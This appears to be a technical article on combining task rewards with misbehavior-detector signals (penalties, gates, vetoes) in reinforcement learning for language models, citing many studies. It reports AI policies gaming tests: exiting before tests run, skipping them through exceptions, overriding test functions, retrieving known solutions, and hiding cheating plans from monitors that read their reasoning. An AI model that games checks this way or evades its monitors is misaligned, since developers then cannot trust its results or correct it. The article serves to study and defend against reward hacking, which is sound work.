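# Combining a task reward with a misbehavior detector's signal in reinforcement learning

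## The two signals and an example to follow

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring behavior more likely and low-scoring behavior less likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, especially for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to actions or answers. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, which for a coding agent may include reading and editing files and running commands over several turns. The task reward is the number a rollout receives for the task itself. In coding, it is usually 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise.

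Tests are an imperfect stand-in for what the developer wants, since a correct solution can fail them and an incorrect one can pass. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) treats reward hacking as a special case of the second error, in which the policy earns the task reward by exploiting a flaw in how the developer measures success, without doing the intended task. One response is to add a second signal from a detector (many papers say "monitor"), which scores each rollout for signs of misbehavior. The training procedure then combines this score with the task reward.

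### Why the task reward alone can teach cheating

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes two coding hacks that a frontier reasoning model learned during training at OpenAI. The model either exited the program before all the tests had run or raised an exception that made the testing framework skip them. Skipping the tests earned the same full reward as writing a working program, so each hack spread to nearly every training environment before staff patched the bugs that allowed it.

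Smaller experiments show how far the process can go. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on programming problems with test results as the only reward. They evaluated the policy on held-out problems every 20 steps of a 120-step run. Across all these evaluations, 82–91% of passing solutions were cheats, depending on the set-up, and only 5–8% of all attempts passed honestly. Their data collection used prompts that told the model to make the tests pass "by any means necessary", which must have encouraged cheating. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) gave no such encouragement. Their coding environment let a response define its own run_tests function, which silently replaced the real one, and every run without a detector on their standard problem set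 still ended in reward hacking.

This happens in large models too. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that all the frontier models it tested exploit flawed specifications, and that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially raises the rate. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites an audit by the software company Cursor in which an auditor model reviewed 731 rollouts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on a coding benchmark. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful rollouts had retrieved a known solution instead of deriving one.

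Repairing the environment helps by closing known loopholes, but a stronger policy may find others. The Qwen Team removed future commits from the repositories their model worked in and cut network access where the task did not need it. After that, rollouts that tampered with the tests passed less often than average (47% against 60%), so tampering no longer helped the model pass. Retrieving a finished solution from elsewhere still helped. Only 4% of rollouts did this, but they passed 72% of the time.

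The same team's results suggest how much a detector can help. With a detector penalizing suspicious access to information, the share of rollouts that passed the tests and also triggered the detector fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, averaged over three benchmarks. The share that passed without triggering it rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. However, these shares were measured with the same detector used in training, so any hack it missed counted as a clean pass, and the true improvement could be smaller.

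### From a reward to a change in behavior

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, in *DeepSeekMath*, and both Jiang's and Wong's groups train with it. The policy produces several rollouts of the same prompt: 64 in the original work, 16 in Wong's experiments, 8 in Jiang's. Each rollout gets a reward r, and its advantage A is its distance from the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

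A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The update then raises the probability of every token in a rollout with a positive advantage and lowers it in a rollout with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can change these probabilities. All tokens in a rollout share one advantage, so if a response with forty lines of decent code and one line that disables the tests gets a positive advantage, the update reinforces all forty-one lines.

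A rollout's advantage depends only on how its reward compares with the others in its group. If all eight rollouts of a prompt fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt, however bad the attempts were. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that this happens whenever a group's rewards are equal. If one of the eight instead disables the tests and passes, the group's mean is 0.125 and the hack's reward is 0.875 above it. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.33, gives the hack an advantage of about 2.6. In a group with four passes and four failures, a pass gets an advantage of 1. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, notes that the largest advantages occur on prompts where nearly all rollouts pass or nearly all fail. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues,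 2025) calls this a difficulty bias and drops the division in its variant, Dr. GRPO.

This bias can reinforce reward hacking. When the policy cannot yet solve a problem, the first hack is the only positive example in its group, and the division more than doubles its weight in the update. Wong and colleagues used the division, and their results are consistent with this effect. Without a detector, all runs hacked on the hard problem set, where the starting model solved 20% of problems, and 60% of runs hacked on an easy set, where it solved 49%. They attribute the difference to the larger supply of correct answers in the easy set. The division may also contribute, but their experiment does not separate the two explanations.

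The examples below use the simpler form of the advantage, reward minus group mean. Leaving out the division scales every advantage within a group by the same positive number, so their signs and ranking stay the same.

GRPO also includes a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting away from a reference model, usually the policy before training. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the drift, and a weight β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty enters the training objective directly and doesn't change the rewards or advantages. Liu and colleagues explain why many recent runs omit it. It was introduced for training on learned reward models, which are accurate only on text similar to what they learned from, and a test suite doesn't have that limit. A learned detector does have it, so the original reason for the KL penalty applies again when a detector is added to the reward,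 even if the task reward comes from tests. However, the penalty does not eliminate reward hacking. In one of Jiang and colleagues' set-ups without a detector, cheats made up 85% of passes at β = 0.1 and 91% at β = 0.0001.

### What a detector reads

The simplest detector is a rule. Baker and colleagues could find the two widespread hacks in their study afterwards by searching the code for fixed text patterns. In a later experiment, they identified cheating by undoing the policy's changes to the tests and rerunning the tests. Such checks need few resources and are hard to dispute, but they find only what their designer anticipated. To work around this, the Qwen Team reviewed fresh rollouts at intervals during training and added newly discovered tricks to the detector's list.

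A judge is a language model prompted to look for misbehavior. It may read the policy's output and actions, its written reasoning, or both. When Baker and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the actions of a stronger model, it caught 60% of the instances of the two hacks. It caught 95% when it also read the reasoning, because the policy often wrote down its plan to cheat. The share of its flags that matched one of the two hacks was about the same, 81% without the reasoning and 77% with it. However, pressure on the reasoning during training can remove the plan from the text without stopping the cheating.

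A probe is a small classifier that reads activations, the internal numbers that the policy computes while it writes. Jiang and colleagues compared many detectors by AUC, which here means the probability that a detector scores a random cheating attempt above a random honest one on the same problem. Random guessing gives 0.5. Their best probe on the activations from code generation reached 0.987, a simple statistical model using 22 features of the finished files reached 0.985, and a combination of the two approaches reached 0.997. A prompted 8-billion-parameter judge scored 0.785 and processed about 1,140 extra tokens per rollout. It was weak in the environment where the policy could edit the tests, but scored 0.995 where the tests were read-only.

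So no type of detector is best in every setting, and the data a detector is trained on may matter more than its type. Wong and colleagues trained one probe on general examples of deception and another on rollouts from their own coding environment. The environment-specific probe caught 92% of hacks, while the general one caught 51%.

Someone also has to decide what counts as misbehavior. Jiang and colleagues distinguish attempted shortcuts from successful ones. An agent that deletes one failing test and then fails another has still tried to cheat. On problems with editable tests, detectors trained only on successful exploits recognized attempts poorly, with AUCs between 0.13 and 0.65, and several rated attempted cheats as less suspicious than honest work. Other cases are ambiguous even to careful readers. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, describes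 an agent that wrote code to read the answers to a programming contest when there were no answers to read. METR counted this as reward hacking but was not sure it was cheating. Such disagreement limits how accurate any detector can be, because accuracy is measured against somebody's labels.

### How far to believe a flag

Most detectors produce a score, which can be put on a scale from 0 to 1. To turn the score into a yes-or-no answer, the detector flags any rollout that scores above a cut-off, also called a threshold. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of misbehaving rollouts that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of well-behaved rollouts that it flags. Lowering the cut-off raises both rates.

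Neither rate gives the probability that a particular flag is correct. That depends also on the base rate, the share of all rollouts that misbehave. Write t for the true positive rate, f for the false positive rate and b for the base rate. Then

share of flags that are correct = t·b / (t·b + f·(1 − b))

Suppose that t = 0.8, f = 0.05, and 20% of rollouts are hacks, which is roughly the base rate in Jiang and colleagues' data. Among 1,000 rollouts, the detector flags 160 of the 200 hacks and 40 of the 800 honest attempts, so 80% of its flags are correct. The same researchers found a hack rate of only about 1% when the prompt did not name the shortcut. At that rate, the detector flags 8 of the 10 hacks and about 50 of the 990 honest attempts, so about 14% of its flags are correct. In a run where hacking has taken over and 90% of rollouts are hacks, more than 99% of its flags are correct.

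A training run can pass through all of these base rates. Early on, when hacks are rare, most of the detector's flags are false positives, even if it does reasonably well on a test set.

Calibration is the corresponding property of the score. A detector is calibrated if, among rollouts it scores at 0.7, about 70% are misbehavior. This matters for any rule that uses the score's value, not just the flag. Calibration also depends on the base rate. If a score of 0.7 is accurate when 20% of rollouts are hacks, it means a probability of about 9% when only 1% are, assuming the detector scores hacks and honest attempts as it did before.

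Raw scores from judges often have no such meaning. Wong and colleagues asked four judges for scores from 0 to 10, rescaled them to between 0 and 1, and looked for the cut-off that would flag about 5% of honest responses in the coding environment. The cut-off was 0.1 for one judge, 0.3 for another and 0.4 for a third. For the fourth, even the strictest cut-off flagged 11%. False positive rates also don't always carry over to new data. The cut-off for their deception probe was chosen to give a 5% rate on the probe's own validation data, but the probe flagged 9.6% of honest responses in the coding environment.

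### The running example

A coding task gives a reward of 1 if all tests pass and 0 otherwise. The policy can make an honest attempt, which passes with probability p = 0.35, or hack the tests, which always earns a reward of 1. The detector flags a hack with probability t = 0.8 and an honest attempt with probability f = 0.05, whether or not that attempt passes.

We take p from Wong and colleagues, whose policy solved about 35% of problems around the time hacking broke out. Our f matches the rate they usually aimed for when setting a cut-off. Our t lies between the values for two of their judges on the same coding data. Qwen3 235B caught 67% of hacks with a false positive rate of 3.5%, and Kimi K2.5 caught 87% with a false positive rate of 4.7%.

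With no detector, honest effort earns 0.35 on average and a hack earns 1. A combining rule has to overcome this gap of 0.65. The example assumes that hacks always succeed, that the detector's errors are random, and that t and f stay fixed. In practice, hacks sometimes fail, and detectors make mistakes in patterns that a policy can learn to exploit.

Averages do not show what a single update does, so here is a group of eight rollouts of one prompt, with a cut-off of 0.5. The last column gives the advantage from the task reward alone.

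| Rollout | Behavior | Task reward | Score | Flag | Advantage without a detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | honest | 1 | 0.1 | no | +0.375 |
| B | honest | 1 | 0.2 | no | +0.375 |
| C | honest | 0 | 0.1 | no | −0.625 |
| D | honest | 0 | 0.2 | no | −0.625 |
| E | honest | 0 | 0.6 | yes (false flag) | −0.625 |
| F | hack | 1 | 0.9 | yes | +0.375 |
| G | hack | 1 | 0.7 | yes | +0.375 |
| H | hack | 1 | 0.3 | no (missed) | +0.375 |

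Five of the eight rollouts pass, so the mean reward is 0.625. The update reinforces honest solutions A and B exactly as much as each of the three hacks, because all five receive the same task reward. In total, the hacks receive +1.125 and the honest attempts −1.125, since the honest failures outweigh the honest successes. The update therefore moves the policy towards hacking, even though it also reinforces two good solutions.

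In this group, the detector catches two of three hacks and wrongly flags one of five honest attempts, a little worse than its long-run rates. This is ordinary luck, since at f = 0.05 a group with five honest attempts contains at least one false flag about 23% of the time.

### The combining rules

The experiments above used several of the rules below. Wong and colleagues tried a fixed penalty for flagged rollouts, a penalty proportional to the detector's score, and screening, which leaves flagged rollouts out of the update. Jiang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the detector's score. Baker and colleagues required a rollout to pass the tests without triggering the detector, which amounts to a veto.

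In the formulas, R is the task reward, s is the detector's score and c is the cut-off. The flag equals 1 if s is above c and 0 otherwise. The weight λ sets the strength of a penalty, d is the highest flagged rate the developer will accept, and r is the reward used to compute the advantage.

| Rule | What it does | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Additive penalty, fixed | Subtracts a set amount from the reward of a flagged rollout | r = R − λ·flag |
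| Additive penalty, proportional | Subtracts more as the score rises | r = R − λ·s |
| Multiplicative gating | Shrinks the task reward as the score rises | r = R·(1 − s) |
| Veto | Sets the reward of a flagged rollout to zero | r = R·(1 − flag) |
| Screening | Leaves flagged rollouts out of the group average and the update | A = R − mean(R of unflagged rollouts) if flag = 0; no update if flag = 1 |
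| Constrained reinforcement learning | Maximizes the task reward under a limit on the flagged rate | maximize mean(R) subject to mean(flag) ≤ d |
| Shield | Checks each action before it runs and blocks or replaces it | run action a if s(a) ≤ c; otherwise block a or run a substitute |

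## Subtracting a penalty

The most direct way to use a detector is to subtract a penalty from the task reward, either a fixed amount λ for every flagged rollout or λ times the detector's score. The proportional penalty needs no cut-off, and even a rollout with a score of 0.1 loses a little reward. Either way, the developer must choose λ, and a value that suits one problem can be too small or too large for another.

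### The break-even penalty

In the running example, a hack earns 1 − λt on average, because it always passes and loses λ whenever the detector flags it. An honest attempt earns p − λf. Honest work pays better when

λ > (1 − p) / (t − f)

The numerator is the reward the policy gains by cheating, before any penalty, and the denominator is how much more often the detector flags cheating than honest work. With p = 0.35, t = 0.8 and f = 0.05, the break-even penalty is 0.65/0.75, or about 0.87. A hack still earns more than an honest attempt at λ = 0.5 (0.60 against 0.325), but less at λ = 1 (0.20 against 0.30).

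Harder problems need a larger penalty. At p = 0.1 the break-even value is 1.2, so if a developer sets λ = 1 to suit the average problem, hacking still has a higher expected reward than honest solving on the hard ones (0.20 against 0.05). Hacking also starts most easily on hard problems. In *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave two small models write access to the test function while they trained on programming problems. On medium and hard problems, both models first tried hacks that failed, then turned to honest solving, and then returned to hacking successfully when honest solving earned too little reward. On easier problems, one of the models never returned to hacking.

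When p = 0, the formula gives 1/0.75, or about 1.33. Any λ above that makes hacking the worse choice on every problem, provided t and f are the same for all problems. As the policy improves, p rises and the λ needed to deter hacking falls. Constrained reinforcement learning uses this by adjusting λ during training.

With a proportional penalty, the average scores of hacks and honest attempts replace t and f. A judge that uses only the bottom of its scale therefore needs a much larger λ than one that spreads its scores out, even if both rank rollouts equally well.

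### The penalty in a single group

The next table shows the advantages of the eight example rollouts, computed as reward minus group mean.

| Rollout | Behavior | Score | No penalty | Fixed, λ = 1 | Fixed, λ = 2 | Proportional, λ = 1 | Proportional, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | honest, passes | 0.1 | +0.375 | +0.75 | +1.125 | +0.66 | +0.95 |
| B | honest, passes | 0.2 | +0.375 | +0.75 | +1.125 | +0.56 | +0.75 |
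| C | honest, fails | 0.1 | −0.625 | −0.25 | +0.125 | −0.34 | −0.05 |
| D | honest, fails | 0.2 | −0.625 | −0.25 | +0.125 | −0.44 | −0.25 |
| E | honest, fails, false flag | 0.6 | −0.625 | −1.25 | −1.875 | −0.84 | −1.05 |
| F | hack, flagged | 0.9 | +0.375 | −0.25 | −0.875 | −0.14 | −0.65 |
| G | hack, flagged | 0.7 | +0.375 | −0.25 | −0.875 | +0.06 | −0.25 |
| H | hack, missed | 0.3 | +0.375 | +0.75 | +1.125 | +0.46 | +0.55 |
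| | All hacks together | | +1.125 | +0.25 | −0.625 | +0.39 | −0.35 |

With a fixed penalty of λ = 1, a flagged hack and an honest failure both end up at −0.25. Hacks are still slightly favored overall, even though λ is above the long-run break-even value of 0.87. The detector did worse than usual in this group, which raised the group's break-even value to about 1.29. A penalty just above the long-run break-even value will favor hacks in many individual groups.

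At λ = 2, the advantage of each flagged hack falls to −0.875, and the hacks' total advantage becomes negative. But the advantages of the honest failures C and D rise to +0.125, so the update now reinforces two programs that don't work, only because the detector did not flag them. The missed hack H gains the same amount, tripling its advantage from +0.375 to +1.125, because the penalties on other rollouts lower the average reward it is compared with.

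The proportional penalty takes less reward from the falsely flagged solution, and it separates H from the honest solutions, which a fixed penalty cannot do. However, it also lets small differences in the judge's scores affect the update. At λ = 2, solution A gets 0.2 more reward than solution B because the judge gave A a score of 0.1 and B a score of 0.2.

### What dividing by the spread does to λ

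GRPO in its original form also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which a larger penalty increases. As a result, raising λ soon stops adding much punishment and instead weakens the effect of the task reward. In the example group with no penalty, the advantage of an honest pass is 2.07 higher than that of an honest failure. This gap shrinks to 1.51 at λ = 1, 0.95 at λ = 2 and 0.21 at λ = 10. The advantage of a flagged hack falls from −0.38 at λ = 1 to −0.83 at λ = 2, but it can never fall below about −1.29 in this group.

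If all rollouts earn the same task reward, dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ. Suppose all eight attempts fail without misbehaving and the detector wrongly flags one. The flagged rollout's advantage is −2.65, whether λ is 0.01 or 10. Without the division, it would be −0.875λ, which is negligible at λ = 0.01.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested this cancellation with a small extra reward for correctly predicting what the environment would show next. Household-task agents trained with it learned to predict perfectly but stopped completing tasks. Their success rates ended at 1% or less whether the extra reward's weight was 0.1, 0.03 or 0.01. Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought success back to the level of the run without the extra reward. The same algebra applies to a misbehavior score, or any other small term, added to a reward that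 is often constant within a group.

A related problem arises when the penalty almost exactly offsets the task reward. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) notes that negatively correlated reward components can shrink the shared standard deviation towards zero, which turns noise into large advantages. A good detector creates this correlation, because hacks both pass the task and get high detector scores. Take a group of four hacks that score 0.95 and four honest failures that score 0.05, with a proportional penalty. At λ = 1, the hacks get a total reward of 0.05 and the failures −0.05. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the hacks an advantage of +1 and the failures −1, the same as without a detector. The hacks' advantage stays at +1 for any λ below about 1.11 and is −1 for any λ above it.

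Some form of division may be worth keeping. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) interprets dividing by the group's standard deviation as an adaptive step size, which adjusts the update to each prompt. However, *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that this division makes updates noisiest on prompts whose rewards vary least. As a compromise, *TRiMS* (2026) proposes keeping the group's mean but dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch. This suits a detector penalty well because the effect of a lone flag at λ = 0.01 stays small and λ has the same meaning for every prompt in the batch.

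### Normalizing each signal separately

Another option is to normalize the signals before adding them. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) compute a separate GRPO advantage for each reward, take the weighted sum and normalize it over the batch. They argue that GRPO loses information when it normalizes a sum. Suppose there are two rollouts and two yes-or-no rewards, and one rollout fails both criteria. GRPO gives the other rollout the same advantage whether it satisfies one criterion or both. Separate normalization gives it twice as much advantage for satisfying both.

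They tested the method on tool calling with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. Average accuracy rose from 30.2% with GRPO to 32.8%, and correct formatting rose from 76.3% to 80.7%. When they kept the plain sum and only dropped the division by the standard deviation, correct formatting fell to 0%. A possible reason is that the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so the format reward had little weight without normalization. If the division is dropped to protect the meaning of λ, the two signals have to be on comparable scales from the start.

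The gains may not carry over to every set-up. Verma (2026) calls GDPO "The Per-Channel Idea That Failed" in a chapter title of *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*.

With a detector, separate normalization makes λ work as a weight again, so a small λ means a small penalty. The lone false flag among eight failures now gets −2.65λ before the batch step. But separate normalization also changes how rollouts rank, and *BalCapRL* (2026) points out that rollouts with equal summed rewards can receive different advantages. With λ = 1, for example, a flagged hack and an honest failure both sum to zero. In a group with three honest passes, four honest failures and one flagged hack, the hack gets −1.65 and each failure −0.62, because a rare flag is far from its group's average. The developer probably wants this if the flag is correct, but early in a run most flags are false,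 and they get the same extra weight.

When most attempts are hacks, the order can reverse, with an honest failure scoring below a flagged hack. In a group with six flagged hacks, one missed hack and one honest failure, the flagged hacks get −0.20, the honest failure −0.91 and the missed hack +2.11. Failure is rare in this group, so separate normalization penalizes the only honest attempt most. This rule may make it hard for a run to recover once hacking dominates.

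It also doesn't make behavior change in proportion to the weights. In a mathematics experiment, Liu, Dong and colleagues rewarded both correct answers and short ones. With either method, lowering the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers on a competition benchmark by at most 1.3 percentage points, and a clear change came only at 0.25. They attribute this to the difference in difficulty, since a policy can learn to give short answers much faster than correct ones.

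### Rewards for looking good

The same imbalance affects any additive penalty. Avoiding a flag raises the total reward by λ whether or not the rollout solves the task, and avoiding flags is often easier than solving tasks.

Verma describes a long run in which this went wrong. A 4-billion-parameter search agent received one reward for answers that overlapped with the correct one and another for answers grounded in the retrieved text, minus penalties for excessive, repeated or malformed searches. By about step 1,000, the training reward had risen to roughly 0.50, but exact-match accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. The agent had learned to search sparingly and look well grounded without being right. The run collapsed at step 1,302. Verma suspected that long outputs were being cut off and doubled the length limit, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416. A run with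 only the correctness reward also collapsed, and the agent flooded the search tool with calls. Verma's solution was to count the behavioral terms only when the answer was correct, which is a form of multiplication.

In the extreme case, the policy stops trying. Suppose it can submit an empty file, which earns 0 and which the detector never flags. An honest attempt beats this only if p − λf is positive, so λ must stay below p/f. A fixed penalty can therefore make honest work the best option only on problems where p is greater than f/t, or 0.0625 in the example. At λ = 1.5, hacking loses on every problem, and the empty file beats honest work only where p is below 0.075.

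Using several detectors together makes this much worse. If three detectors each flag 5% of honest attempts, and each flag subtracts λ = 1.5, an honest attempt loses 0.225 on average. An empty file then earns more on average than an honest attempt on every problem with p below 0.225. The starting model in Wong and colleagues' experiments solved 20% of their hard set, so these penalties could have taught it to submit empty files for many of those problems.

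*RLNVR* (Krishnan and Evans, 2025) reports a similar result from training a 0.5-billion-parameter model to write social media posts. Posts typically earned a reward between 0.1 and 0.8. Five penalties, for faults such as repetition and copying the prompt, each subtracted 0.1 to 0.3, and one post could incur all five. The model learned to echo familiar text, at first its prompt and later its system instructions. The developers cut the penalties by 60–75% and recommend keeping the maximum combined penalty below half of a typical positive reward. This is a mostly qualitative account of one small model, but the figures support the diagnosis that the penalties were too large, because a post that incurred all five would lose at least 0.5, which could exceed its reward.

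This rule of thumb does not suit a penalty meant to deter cheating, because half of a task reward of 1 is 0.5, well below the break-even value of 0.87. It is safer to keep the misbehavior penalty large and reduce the false positive rate or the number of other penalties. One can also take the maximum of several detectors' penalties instead of their sum, which caps the total penalty on each rollout at λ.

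### Floors and flat rates

Some reward functions never go below zero. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) used one in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* to train a model on a competition mathematics problem. A judge gave partial credit for correct steps, and the reward function subtracted 0.3 for going in circles and 0.5 for a missing final answer, then replaced any negative total with zero. An attempt that had 0.2 of partial credit and went in circles therefore scored zero whether or not it gave a final answer. The minimum of zero did no visible harm in that experiment, where the model had no tests to tamper with.

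With a detector, flooring the reward at zero limits deterrence. Once λ reaches 1, a flagged hack earns zero, so raising λ further changes nothing and the floored penalty is the same rule as a veto. A hack then earns 1 − t = 0.20 on average, and an honest attempt earns p(1 − f). At p = 0.35, the honest attempt earns 0.33, more than the hack. At p = 0.1, it earns only 0.095, less than the hack, and no value of λ can fix this. The floor's one advantage is that an empty file can never earn more than an honest attempt.

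Another weakness of a flat penalty is that it doesn't increase with the severity of the offense. Suppose that special-casing one test raises the chance of passing from 0.35 to 0.5, that overwriting the whole test suite raises it to 1, and that the detector flags both with probability 0.8. With a penalty of λ, the expected reward is 0.5 − 0.8λ for the minor offense and 1 − 0.8λ for the major one. The major offense is better by 0.5 at every λ, so a policy that cheats gets the most reward by cheating as thoroughly as possible. Likewise, once an agent has done something in a rollout that is certain to be flagged, further violations in the same rollout add no penalty. Economists who study crime call this the problem of marginal deterrence.

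A proportional penalty solves this only if the score measures severity. Most scores measure confidence, so an obvious small offense can receive a larger penalty than a well-hidden large one. It is better to have the detector identify the type of offense and to set a penalty for each type. By the break-even condition, the minimum penalty is the amount the offense adds to the chance of passing, divided by t − f for that offense. In this example, special-casing needs a penalty of at least 0.15/0.75 = 0.2, and overwriting the suite needs at least 0.87. Offenses that the detector often misses need larger penalties.

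### How large a penalty guarantees safe behavior

Researchers working on robots and simulated agents have looked for the smallest penalty that makes the best policy safe. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves that a finite threshold exists and depends on the reward function, the discount rate and the longest time an unavoidable failure can take to happen. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) derives a penalty large enough that any action leading to an unsafe state is worth less than any safe action.

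Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, give an explicit formula for tasks that end in either a safe or an unsafe state. They replace the reward in unsafe states with

(R_min − R_max) · D / C

or with R_min, if that is lower. R_min and R_max are the smallest and largest rewards in the task. D is the longest expected time to finish under any policy, and C is the smallest difference that a change of policy can make to the chance of ending safely. With any lower reward in the unsafe states, every optimal policy minimizes the probability of reaching them, whatever the other rewards are. They also found a cost, as larger penalties made learning slower.

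Like the break-even condition, the formula divides a range of rewards by a difference in probabilities. If a flag counts as the unsafe state and a rollout as a single step, then D = 1 and C = 0.75, and the formula gives −1.33. This matches the break-even penalty for a policy that never solves the task honestly.

There are three obstacles to applying such theorems to a language model. First, the theorems assume that the unsafe states are known. If a detector identifies them instead, the guarantee covers only what the detector flags, so a policy can satisfy it while cheating in ways the detector misses.

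A second difficulty is that rare violations require very large penalties. *The Oversight Game* (2025), which studies an agent that can act alone or ask for oversight, obtains a finite penalty only by assuming that every unsafe policy commits a violation with at least some probability η. The required penalty is proportional to 1/η. Deterring a policy that cheats once in 10,000 rollouts would therefore require a penalty thousands of times larger than deterring one that cheats in most of them. At that size, the penalties from false flags would outweigh the task reward.

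Finally, many training methods keep the policy partly random. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) shows that under entropy regularization, which rewards randomness, a finite penalty can bring the risk below any chosen tolerance but not to zero. GRPO's KL penalty has a similar effect. If hacking and honest work are two single actions, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of hacking by exp(g/β), where g is the hack's expected reward minus the honest attempt's. At β = 0.1 and λ = 1, g is −0.10 and the odds fall only to 37% of the reference model's. At λ = 2, g is −0.85 and they fall about 5,000-fold. A developer who wants hacking to be rare therefore needs a penalty clearly above the break-even value.

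### Advantage Modification

Wu and Tang tested an additive penalty based on the policy's own activations, which they call Advantage Modification. Despite its name, the method changes the reward before GRPO computes the advantage. They wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the speaker took an illegitimate shortcut, and used the average difference in activations as a "shortcut direction". Each rollout's score is the projection of its activations onto this direction. They standardize the scores within the group to get z, and subtract α·max(z, 0) from the reward, which penalizes only rollouts with above-average scores. When standardizing, they divide by the standard deviation or 0.1, whichever is larger, to prevent tiny differences in score from producing large penalties.

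A multiplicative variant scales the reward by 1 − α·σ(z) when z is positive, where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. Both variants used α = 2. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing all tests. The table gives the share of hacks on held-out problems where the model could edit the tests, and the share of problems it solved where it could not.

| Training | Phi-4-mini: hacks | Phi-4-mini: solved | Llama-3.2-3B: hacks | Llama-3.2-3B: solved |
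|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Additive | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Multiplicative | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

The additive variant also left hack rates of 48% and 44% on two Qwen3 models, while the multiplicative variant left 18% and 16%. For comparison, Phi-4-mini solved 15.2% of problems and Llama 6.8% after training without access to the tests.

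The size of the penalty explains much of the additive variant's weakness. A successful hack earns 3.5. If its detector score is one standard deviation above the group's average, the penalty of 2 leaves it with 1.5, three times what an honest program earns for only compiling. At the same α and z, the multiplicative variant multiplies 3.5 by −0.46, leaving −1.6. Because the penalties differ so much in strength at α = 2, comparing the variants there doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying rather than subtracting. Penalty size also seems to matter within the multiplicative variant, which still left a hack rate of 84% with Phi-4-mini at α = 1, where the factor stays positive.

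Standardizing within the group weakens the penalty further. When all rollouts in a group are hacks, those with below-average scores lose nothing, and when all are honest, some lose reward anyway. Raising α did not fix this, since the additive variant solved fewer problems at α = 5 than at α = 2. Wu and Tang explain that subtraction, unlike multiplication, which takes the most from the rollouts that earned the most, takes the same amount whatever a rollout earned, so a penalty large enough to cancel a hack's reward of 3.5 also falls on honest programs that earned 0.5 or nothing.

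## Multiplying the reward by the detector's verdict

Multiplication takes a share of what an attempt earned instead of a fixed amount. In its simplest form, called a soft gate, the reward is

r = R·(1 − s)

An attempt that passes the tests with a detector score of 0.1 keeps 90% of its reward, and one that passes with a score of 0.9 keeps 10%. If the detector gives only 0 or 1, the gate keeps the whole reward or removes it, so it becomes a veto.

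Expanding the formula gives r = R − s·R. With a task reward of 0 or 1, a soft gate is therefore a proportional penalty with λ = 1 that applies only to attempts that pass.

### Good conduct earns nothing by itself

Under a soft gate, a failed attempt earns zero, however innocent it looks. An empty file also earns zero, and an honest attempt never earns less, so the policy gains nothing by giving up. Wong and colleagues did not test a multiplicative rule, but it would prevent a failure they found with a proportional penalty. When the penalty had twice the weight of the correctness reward, 40% of their runs ended with a policy that gave only incorrect answers.

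The soft gate also has no λ to choose. Honest work pays better than hacking when

p·(1 − average score of honest passes) > 1 − average score of hacks

If honest passes score 0.15 on average and p = 0.35, hacks must score above about 0.70 for honest work to earn more reward on average. At p = 0.1, they must score above 0.915. If the detector's scores for hacks are too low, the plain gate has no parameter that the developer can adjust to compensate. If hacks score only 0.4 on average, they keep 60% of their reward, and honest work earns more only on problems that the policy solves more than about 70% of the time.

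For this reason, *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) raises the factor to a power γ, giving r = R·(1 − s)^γ. A larger γ reduces the reward much more for attempts the detector scores high than for those it scores low. Someone has to tune γ, since it sets the strength of the penalty.

### The gate in a single group

The table shows the soft gate applied to the eight example rollouts, with the factor unchanged (γ = 1) and squared (γ = 2). The mean reward is 0.35 for γ = 1 and 0.255 for γ = 2.

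| Rollout | Behavior | Score | Reward, γ = 1 | Advantage, γ = 1 | Reward, γ = 2 | Advantage, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | honest, passes | 0.1 | 0.90 | +0.55 | 0.81 | +0.555 |
| B | honest, passes | 0.2 | 0.80 | +0.45 | 0.64 | +0.385 |
| C | honest, fails | 0.1 | 0 | −0.35 | 0 | −0.255 |
| D | honest, fails | 0.2 | 0 | −0.35 | 0 | −0.255 |
| E | honest, fails, false flag | 0.6 | 0 | −0.35 | 0 | −0.255 |
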